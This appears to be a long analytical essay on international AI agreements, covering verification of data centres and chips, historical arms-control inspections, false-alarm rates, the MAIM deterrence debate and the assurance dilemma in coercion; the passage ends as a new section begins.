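### The dead zone for arms control

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 weapon technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how deeply they are integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is deeply integrated. The paper compares its classification with 29 episodes of arms control.

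| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with limited access: warships, aircraft |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 |

In the dead zone, inspections thorough enough to prove compliance expose too much for any state to accept. Of the five technologies in this zone, only biotechnology has produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacks a proper verification system.

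Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. They argue that inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, whereas AI inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and how the state uses its models. They instead want leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring it to carry digital watermarks or run on separate hardware. This might help governments limit AI weapons, but it would help much less with an agreement on research, where the dangerous system may be a general-purpose model that no army has yet adopted.

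The historical evidence also applies to AI less directly than it seems to. Vaynman and Volpe left out of their data any technology that only improves other weapons, such as electricity, but their later chapter says AI is this kind of technology. They expected most of the excluded technologies to fall in the dead zone and have no treaties. They thought including them would have unfairly favoured their theory, because states had little to gain from limiting these technologies anyway. That leaves five cases, none of them much like a data centre full of specialised chips. Daley thinks such a data centre falls awkwardly between a missile silo and a biology laboratory. It is large, uses a lot of power and depends on a narrow supply chain, but it may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency at once.

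A technology can also move into or out of the dead zone. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from the same facilities. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the two sides could limit them without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the rockets and where they were based. Either way, governments could make AI easier to inspect by keeping military work out of the data centres they expect to open to inspectors.

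### Which ways of checking AI work today

Several groups of researchers dispute the dead-zone argument's assumption that inspectors have to see secrets to check them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI that relies on thousands of specialised chips could be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation includes secure ways to check hardware without revealing private information, and an initial inspection system that governments could quickly expand.

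The fullest reply is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the University of Oxford. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small data centres and that armies will use AI for secret work. They still think governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

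Their method relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A device on the data centre's network cables turns the passing data into short codes and sends the codes to both governments, while the data stays where it is. Later, the inspecting government picks some records at random, and the host reveals them only inside a neutral data centre that both sides have built and checked. Computers there confirm that the records match the codes and test whether the work broke a rule, and only the answer leaves the building. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar combination of network devices and random sampling. Sampling keeps the work manageable because, even if only 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

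Neither government could rely on a single method, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers: security features inside AI chips, network devices, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but they work only if someone involved is willing to talk. The technical layers could provide much stronger evidence, but a determined state could probably get round them until engineers solve a long list of problems.

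*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, while most of the other methods it studies need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers physical inspection usable now, but notes that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

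| Method | Readiness | What the host risks exposing |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Usable now | Layout, capacity and staff |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now, with uncertain reliability | Whatever the staff know |
| Satellites and intelligence | Already in use | Nothing by consent |
| Network devices and power sensors | Perhaps months to years of development | Narrow data, if the devices are secure |
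| Security features in chips | Partly available, but doubtful against a hostile state | Little in principle |
| Neutral data centre | Still to be built | Little in principle |

Most of the methods that work today are intrusive, and those that would protect secrets are unfinished. Scher and Thiergart suggest that access can often substitute for missing technology, but a suspicious host does not want to give that access. On detailed rules about training, Vaynman and Volpe are roughly right about the present, but they may be wrong about the future because the obstacle they call insurmountable is partly an engineering problem.

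Engineers are still developing verification methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips without a processor that both governments have to trust. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The names seem to correspond to human checks, cryptographic evidence and monitoring built into hardware. The researchers say that the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more research and testing. It is encouraging that researchers from both sides wrote this together, though it commits neither government to anything.

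Even a perfect system for watching known data centres would miss secret ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, because relatively few companies make them. Some rules are harder to check than others. Baker and colleagues address work that uses thousands of chips for months, but a team may discover a better training method using far fewer chips. If it did, a limit on training runs would allow much more capable models than the negotiators intended. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI weapons to remain very hard to verify, because the devices move around and armies guard them closely.

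*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that governments could misuse tools for verifying rules on research itself, and that published work on verification could teach cheaters what to avoid.

### Missile inspections and better relations

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how rivals can make intrusive inspections acceptable. Many of the banned missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not track them. In talks between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either.

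Between 1985 and 1987, the negotiators found a narrower solution. Inspectors would watch a single missile factory in each country, and the Americans developed a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals' objections did more to protect military incompetence than military power. In Coe and Vaynman's account, both sides came to see the trade-off as mild. The evidence supports them, though it is hard to measure how severe a government thinks a trade-off is except by its willingness to sign.

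*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) recounts how, from 1988, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. These inspections continued for 13 years. Each side could also make short-notice visits to other sites, at first 20 a year, then 15 and finally 10. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

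Relations had begun to improve before the inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and met Ronald Reagan twice before they settled the terms of inspection. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change inside a country can lead rivals who expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification, and the INF Treaty seems to fit. Relations kept improving after the inspectors arrived, so having them live beside each country's missile factories at least did not prevent that. The upheaval in the Soviet Union again makes it hard to tell how much the inspections contributed.

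New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, shows the opposite sequence. It allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year. Inspections continued despite the bad relations that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, but they did not noticeably improve those relations. The governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from getting equal access in the United States.

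In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty altogether. He complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases after, he said, helping Ukraine to attack them. He may have had other motives, but his complaint illustrates the trade-off in allowing inspections, since a visit that proves compliance in peacetime may help an enemy choose targets in a war. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but the United States could no longer check on site. The treaty expired in February 2026.

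A War on the Rocks comparison of past agreements finds that arms control is possible in both tense and calmer periods. The missile treaties suggest that inspections need at least some political restraint to continue. An AI agreement would be especially at risk if one government believed that the other was preparing to sabotage the data centres it was inspecting.

### Who inspects, and who dares to accuse

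At a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. These institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten clauses that forbid interference with a rival's satellites and other national monitoring systems are in two-party treaties.

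On this basis they recommend a new international body for AI that would monitor computing power continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong. The database is better evidence of what negotiators have written than of what worked, and mechanisms in the same treaty are hardly independent of one another. The database also suggests that the United States and China would probably inspect each other if only they signed an agreement. An international body would have trouble finding staff in any case. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

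The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a useful test of whether states will use strong inspection rights. Its inspectors routinely visit declared sites, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice. The accused state cannot refuse, although it can cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to the complaint. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

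No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states do not use such inspections when the violator has a powerful protector. That may explain some cases, but an accuser also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and it may have less confrontational options. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the convention's inspectors to analyse samples on British soil rather than demand an inspection in Russia. The right to demand an inspection may also have deterred some cheating. Because no member has used it, we cannot tell these effects apart.

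For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing power automatically trigger an inspection. Governments would not have to make the difficult decision to accuse someone, but the system would also react to harmless irregularities, and there could be many of them.

### False alarms and the case for consultation

A test that is usually right can still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose 5% of parties cheat, and an inspection system flags 90% of the cheaters but also 10% of the honest parties. The table shows the results for 1,000 parties, 50 of whom cheat.

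| | Cheats flagged | Honest parties flagged | Chance that a flagged party is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two independent flags | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |

If governments punished after one flag, about two-thirds of the punished parties would be innocent, compared with fewer than one-fifth if they waited for a second independent flag. The second check would also clear 4.5 of the 45 cheats that the first one caught.

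Frequent monitoring makes false alarms more likely. If each check had a 10% chance of wrongly failing an honest government, a government that went through ten independent checks in a year would have a 65% chance of failing at least one. Continuous monitoring of data centres would involve far more than ten checks, so it would need a much lower error rate.

Existing suspicion also changes what a flag means. An official who starts with a 5% suspicion of cheating should raise it to 32% after one flag, while an official who starts at 50% should raise it to 90%. The same flag could look like a probable mistake to one government and near proof to another. Clean results reassure suspicious governments most. The official who starts at 50% should drop to 10% after a single clean inspection. This is a good reason to begin inspections before a crisis, when each side can still build a record of clean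 results.

The second check has to be independent of the first. If a harmless job makes a data centre's power use look like a forbidden training run, reading the power meter again will probably produce the same false alarm. If half of the honest parties that fail the first check also fail the second, a party that fails both has actually broken the agreement only 46% of the time. A better second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as network records or interviews with the engineers.

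Consultation can supply evidence about a suspected violation. The accused government can explain what the chips were doing and offer records for inspectors to check. An honest government has good reason to cooperate, and inspectors can learn something even from a refusal, though the government may only be protecting other secrets. If the parties punish before they consult, they lose this information and give the accused government a reason to close its sites to inspectors.

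Consultation also takes time, which a cheater could use to finish its project. In the earlier illustration, each month of undetected racing gave the cheater a one-in-ten chance of outright victory. If it keeps racing during a second month of checking, its total chance rises from 10% to 19%, and the discount factor needed to deter it rises from about 0.37 to 0.41. That added risk seems worth accepting for many fewer false accusations, as long as the talks have a deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a member up to ten days to answer another's request for clarification, and an AI agreement could set a similar deadline while keeping the monitoring equipment running. Daley wants any agreement to include a rapid challenge process, with consequences that start with closer inspection and can go as far as suspending access to each other's markets.

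## The threat of escalation behind an agreement

Inspectors might find a forbidden training run, and the accused government might negotiate until the deadline without stopping it. If that government expects the finished system to make it too powerful for other countries to coerce, losing access to foreign markets may not persuade it to stop. Some strategists think its rivals can already make a stronger threat, to disable the project before it succeeds.

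### The logic of MAIM

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It argues that a rival that alone had superintelligence might overpower even nuclear-armed states or lose control of the system. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the proposal, adds that promises would not help much. Russia, for instance, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Threatened states would therefore try to disable a rival's superintelligence project while they still could, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start one.

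Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development on their own rather than assisting human researchers as they do today. They think a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one and leave people little oversight of what the systems built. An agreement barring AI from designing its own successors without human supervision would forbid much the same thing, so MAIM could serve as the threat behind it.

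*Superintelligence Strategy* denies that it advocates attacking anyone's AI facilities. It presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between major powers and suggests ways to make it stable. Delaney's review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, distinguishes the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a government that followed the recommendation would have to prepare attacks to make its threats believable.

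The proposal relies on an escalation ladder, in which a state that objects to a rival's project begins with limited interference and becomes more forceful if the rival continues. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the early steps show that the state is worried and willing to go further. Reserving the severe steps for especially dangerous research should push the rival towards safer methods. A rival that continues anyway has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and other states can infer something about its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. Delaney adds that escalating gradually leaves time for a settlement.

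### How MAIM differs from nuclear retaliation

The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. MAD works by threatening revenge, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone, because it considers the rival's project an imminent threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore describes MAIM as "a sort of hyperactive Mutually Assured Destruction", with a constant danger of pre-emptive action.

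*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason why revenge would not work in a race to AGI. In its nuclear comparison, a first strike costs I and succeeds with probability π. Success is worth V, and failure brings destruction worth −D. A country gains by striking only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. If a strike has an even chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020 to justify it. If the chance is only one in ten, because most of the other side's weapons would survive, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100. So the prospect of retaliation keeps both countries from striking. But in the paper's model of the AGI race, a leader that builds AGI and keeps control of it dominates everyone else completely, so no one can retaliate.

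Delaney doubts that domination would be so complete, because even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralise every nuclear weapon before the other side noticed. If governments expected their nuclear forces to survive, they would have less need to disable a rival's project. MAIM is therefore most relevant if superintelligence would overturn nuclear deterrence, which nobody can test in advance.

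Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on a victim knowing who sabotaged its project, since the risk of sabotage can deter either way. This fits badly with the ladder. A malfunction of unknown origin may slow a project, but the developer won't learn from it which line was crossed or whom to negotiate with. An attack meant to enforce an agreement would need a known attacker, a stated reason and a way to end it.

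### Why the threat needs a deal

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that even a credible threat might not deter a determined state. The state would lose its project whether it halted the work itself or a rival disabled it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still slow such a state and steer it away from the riskiest methods. They also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected a strong response.

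The objection is correct if a government gets nothing for halting. Suppose that finishing first is worth 100 points to a country and that its rival has a 90% chance of disabling the project. Racing is then worth 10 points on average. Halting is worth nothing without an agreement and 20 points with one, perhaps because the two countries share safety research and neither expects the other to overtake it. These invented numbers give four cases:

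| | No threat | 90% chance that the rival disables the project |
|---|---|---|
| **No agreement** | Races (100 against 0) | Races (10 against 0) |
| **Agreement** | Races (100 against 20) | Restrains itself (10 against 20) |

In this example, restraint is the better choice only when the threat and the agreement are combined. A more damaging attack could deter the country without an agreement, because the payoff from racing would be negative if the attack reduced the country's payoff by more than about 11 points beyond the loss of the project. But the most damaging attacks are also the most likely to start a war.

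The combination also fails if the rival might attack anyway. If an attack would wipe out the 20 points from the agreement, a country that believes the chance of attack is above 50% even if it complies would do better by racing. The rival therefore has to combine its threat with assurance that it won't attack a country that complies.

### From threats to transparency

Hendrycks and Khoja think threats can produce an agreement as well as enforce one. They call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that governments will not rush to set up verification without a strong reason, and that the need to keep deterrence stable is one. Reluctant states may accept transparency under pressure. Once rivals can see more of each other's work, they can enforce narrower rules. Inspections and other agreed checks could eventually supplement spying and sabotage as the basis of deterrence.

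A government that fears an attack has a reason to show that its data centres are harmless, but also a reason to hide them or defend them better. Hendrycks and Khoja think that defence would be slow and expensive enough to hurt a country's competitiveness, and that a state that fortified its projects but refused to talk would reveal hostile intentions. The cost argument seems sound for the next few years, because the largest data centres are hard to conceal. The argument about intentions is weaker, since a government might fortify a data centre against criminals, terrorists or a third country.

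The threat also makes inspections more dangerous for the host. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states reject inspections that reveal too much about their weaknesses, and under MAIM the inspectors work for a government that openly reserves the right to disable what they are inspecting. The host would probably let them see less as a result. An inspection system that reveals only whether the host is complying would help, but the technology for it is unfinished. Threats could therefore create demand for transparency several years before anyone can provide it safely.

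The Cold War offers some evidence that the threat of escalation can lead to an agreement. When new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe in November 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. It returned in 1985, and the superpowers signed the INF Treaty in 1987. The American missiles gave Moscow something to bargain for, but Gorbachev's rise to power makes it hard to say how much they contributed to the treaty.

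Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme in September 2025, but Iran is a less encouraging case. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judged in November 2026 that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate the programme away had not succeeded so far. Carrying out the threat also reduced transparency, because Iran suspended cooperation with IAEA inspectors in July 2025, a month after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

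MAIM's defenders could fairly reply that they want to delay dangerous projects, which attacks can do without ending a programme. The United States and China could also threaten each other in a way that Iran could not threaten its attackers. This mutual threat might make both countries more cautious, or give each a reason to act first.

The claim that transparency allows narrower rules is the most convincing part of the pathway. A state that can see only a data centre's size and power supply has to base its threats on them, and would object to ordinary commercial work. If it could confirm that people were still directing the research, it could confine its threat to fully automated research, and a country that complied would have less to fear. Verification could therefore make deterrence less hostile even if neither government gave up the ability to attack.

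Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious than Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect cooperation to grow out of deterrence. They think deterrence could delay very advanced AI and so give researchers more time to make it safe. It could also give societies more time to adapt, but only "insofar as it does not undermine cooperation". That condition may be hard to meet. Joint safety research, for example, requires engineers to discuss how their systems fail, and governments would be reluctant to allow this if a rival was looking for ways to make those systems fail.

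Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see a risk to safety research. A state preparing to confront a powerful adversary would want AI systems that are good at beating opponents, and this may encourage the systems to seek power. They concede that countries would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much deterrence would add to this risk.

### Self-defence or coercion

Rehman and colleagues call a threat to sabotage another country's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is mistaking self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and the states that threaten to stop it are trying to preserve a balance of power. They expect international norms to change once officials understand what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded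 absurd in 1930.

Their answer works if everyone agrees that the project is a bid for dominance. But the government behind it may sincerely believe that it is only keeping up with rivals, and would then see "self-defence" against it as an unprovoked attack. Delaney also distinguishes between kinds of interference. States already tolerate a good deal of hacking, but an armed strike on another country's civilian AI projects is far outside current norms.

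An agreement could settle part of this dispute. If two governments had signed a ban on fully automated AI research, a state responding to a breach could point to a rule the other had accepted. Without such a rule, each government judges for itself when the other's research threatens its survival.

### Seeing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold objects that states can't observe each other's AI development well and that sudden jumps in capability may surprise them. Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both problems make conflict more likely, but say they are problems with the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports part of this reply by arguing that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into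 war.

The reply is right that states would fear each other's projects without MAIM, but the policy changes which responses officials have ready when an alarm goes off. Many alarms may be false, as in the earlier inspection example. A false alarm does little harm if officials respond with a phone call, but sabotage could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a case in which a government wrongly believes that its rival has hidden its most advanced training run in a particular data centre, attacks the site to uphold deterrence, and risks nuclear escalation.

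David Abecassis asks whether the threat could come in time even with good intelligence. A recursion might reach superintelligence in only days or weeks, and a state that waited for it to begin would then have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. If a recursion were faster, they would use better transparency to set earlier red lines, meaning thresholds that would provoke a response. But the earlier the red lines, the more harmless research the parties would have to give up.

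Red lines may also be unclear. Delaney notes that a country could add computing power and automate its research little by little, so that no single step looked serious enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find the threshold. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable".

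Both comparisons have limits. Rivals may have left the American power grid alone for other reasons, such as having little to gain from attacking it in peacetime. Vague laws work partly because courts interpret them, and no court would rule on whether a laboratory had automated too much. Attackers also know when they are attacking a power grid, whereas a company might gradually begin a recursion without anyone deciding to.

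Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the more basic problem that MAIM works only if governments believe in it. A government that doubts that its rival fears superintelligence will not take the threat seriously and may enter a confrontation by mistake. They compare this to the familiar danger in nuclear crises that one side fails to understand the other's warning. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend continuing talks to reduce the risk. If talks fail, they say, the first attacks will show that the target has crossed a line, though a government might not interpret such an attack calmly.

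### Staying open to disruption

MAIM depends on states being able to disable each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to avoid protecting these projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, objects that staying open to disruption conflicts with good security. A laboratory that a rival government can enter may also be open to criminals, terrorists or other states that want to steal a dangerous model.

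Delaney argues that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might advise the United States not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see its projects and have less reason to consider an armed strike. Someone who prefers the race would want to protect the data centres in advance. It would be strange for an agreement on safe AI to require members to leave dangerous models poorly protected.

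However, better security can change the threat without removing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if quieter forms of sabotage stopped working, the only remaining threat would be open military attack, and deterrence would become much less stable. Katzke and Futerman add that strict security probably means concentrating a project in fewer places, which would make it more vulnerable to a single attack.

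States could escape part of this dilemma by giving agreed inspectors access while keeping everyone else out. Rivals could then monitor the project without easily being able to steal from it. The project would still have to be vulnerable to some forceful response, or the deterrent would disappear. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone's progress. A country that expected to survive its rival's success would have less reason to attack. But this approach would not enforce a limit on research, and resilience might not be enough if someone lost control of a superintelligence.

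Threats against data centres will probably also become less effective with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers advance without huge, easily identified sites, so deterrence could delay progress but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary, but hope it will last some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify.

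### How likely states are to act

Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the state that might intervene:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

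Multiplying the three gives about 25%. This is one author's judgement, and it is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each estimate by ten points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten points would give 15%.

Delaney estimates a 42% chance that China acts effectively and a 40% chance that the United States then refuses to back down. Together these estimates imply about a 17% chance of such a confrontation, not far below the chance that MAIM works as its defenders hope. Delaney leaves open whether MAIM would be desirable, since that depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe and how one values a future shared with China. Research on verification is one of the few measures Delaney recommends either way.

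Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a calmer conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, where they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They take a framework from the study of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later, and apply it to three ways in which pressure for an attack might lead to war. According to the newsletter Import AI, the framework has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well different preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

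They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same result. If this result is right, the danger may be that a leader uses threats of attack to keep everyone else behind, whereas MAIM's defenders mostly imagine weaker states using them to restrain the leader. China, or any other country that was behind, might then see an agreement backed by such threats as a way to make American superiority permanent.

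The finding comes from political analysis, since nobody has observed a state with AGI, but simulations provide another kind of evidence. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an American president during a fictional crisis. They learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A simulated National Security Advisor then led a discussion of the options. Participants who believed more strongly that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage tended to give more aggressive advice.

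In a more violent war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which Katzke and Futerman cite, states that fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict. The researchers thought such states would probably feel justified in attacking because no treaty protected their autonomy after a rival deployed its system. Players in a game risk nothing, so how often they go to war is weak evidence of how likely a real war is. The researchers' explanation is more useful because it suggests an agreement could reduce the temptation to attack by protecting states that fall behind.

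The RAND study and both simulations suggest that beliefs about AGI matter a great deal. According to the passage that Import AI quotes, preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Much the same beliefs make MAIM credible, and in Katzke and Futerman's argument, fear of superintelligence also makes mutual restraint attractive. Officials who try to convince Beijing or Washington that superintelligence is dangerous may therefore make both an agreement and an attack more likely.

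### Written and unspoken threats

Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Governments could therefore leave the threat unstated or write it into an agreement, just as some draft AI treaties specify penalties.

Unspoken threats are easy to misread. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation can't show how often this happens, but if experienced people can misread troop movements, they could easily misread an unexplained failure in a data centre.

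An ambiguous threat can fail to deter a country that underestimates the chance of attack. Suppose a country gains 40 points by automating part of its AI research, which would not provoke an attack, and 80 by automating all of it, but would end up with −40 if its rival attacked. If the country sees an even chance of attack after full automation, that option is worth 20 on average, so it stops at partial automation. If it thinks the chance is only one in five, full automation is worth 56 on average, so it goes ahead. If the rival had intended to attack all along, the two countries would then fight because the first had underestimated the risk.

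A written threat makes that mistake less likely. Both governments have accepted it, so it is also harder to dismiss as aggression, which partly answers Rehman and colleagues' objection. And it can protect a compliant country by ruling out attacks over anything the agreement permits.

A government would find it very hard to sign a document that allows a foreign power to disable its companies' data centres. Its opponents at home would call this surrender, and both countries would be reminded of the worst possible outcome whenever they discussed the agreement. If the agreement defined precisely what would trigger the threat, each side would also know how far it could safely go.

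An unspoken threat is easier to drop than a stated one, and officials can meet without first arguing over a list of punishments. The hostility is less open but may last longer, because a country that doesn't know what would provoke an attack cannot be sure it has done enough to avoid one.

Governments could divide the ladder between the two forms. The agreement would set out the milder responses, such as consultation, extra inspections and the loss of trade benefits, without needing to mention sabotage. This would make the most likely responses predictable and avoid a clause that governments could probably never sign. Each side would still know that the other might do something worse if the written steps failed. The arrangement would be safest if both agreed to complete those steps before considering anything else, though a government that thought it had only weeks to act might not keep that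 promise.

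## Assuring a rival that compliance will be respected

A threat to punish a forbidden training run works only if stopping the run avoids the punishment. The promise not to punish a country that complies can be harder to believe than the threat.

Suppose that obeying a demand costs a country V and that punishment would cost it P. The country puts the chance of punishment at d if it defies the demand and at a if it complies. Complying is the better choice when

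(d − a) × P > V

Suppose P is 100, V is 30, d is 60% and a is 20%. The left side is then 40, so the country complies. Its rival then moves forces into position to look more determined, which raises d to 90%. Those forces would also be useful for an unprovoked attack, so a rises to 65%. The left side falls to 25 and the country defies the demand, even though the threat is more credible. Doubling the punishment would make compliance worthwhile again, but if a were as high as d, no punishment would be severe enough.

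### The assurance dilemma

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this problem the assurance dilemma: the steps a state takes to make its threat believable also make its promise to hold back less believable. The dilemma may help explain why strong countries so often fail to get their way. Estimates of how often American threats have worked range from 18% to 31%. Scholars long assumed that the promise needed no special effort, because punishment also hurts the state that inflicts it, and a state that already has what it wanted gains nothing by punishing. American officials seem to have made the same assumption. White House national security strategies published since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times more threats than assurances of this kind.

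Targets have good reasons to doubt that they will be spared if they comply. The state making the demand may want a war and be using diplomacy as cover, or may want to weaken its rival further after it makes a concession. Even a sincere government may keep punishing a country that has met one demand because it's still angry about another. It may also lose control of the decision, for instance if its legislature refuses to lift sanctions or an ally attacks on its own. Finally, a concession can reveal something that makes the target look more dangerous, such as a secret weapons programme.

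Pauly recommends a remedy for each of the last three problems. Governments can attach a separate penalty to each demand, so that meeting one brings some relief. They can keep people who might wreck a deal out of the negotiations. They can also tell the target privately what they already know, so that confessing reveals nothing new.

The promise does not have to be certain. Pauly describes giving in as a gamble, which a country may accept if the alternative is bad enough. States have threatened sanctions or force at least 21 times to stop another country's nuclear weapons programme, and they won some concession in 15 of those cases. That is about twice the usual success rate for coercion, but Pauly counts even partial and temporary concessions, and he does not treat the figure as evidence for the theory.

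### An experiment on threats and promises

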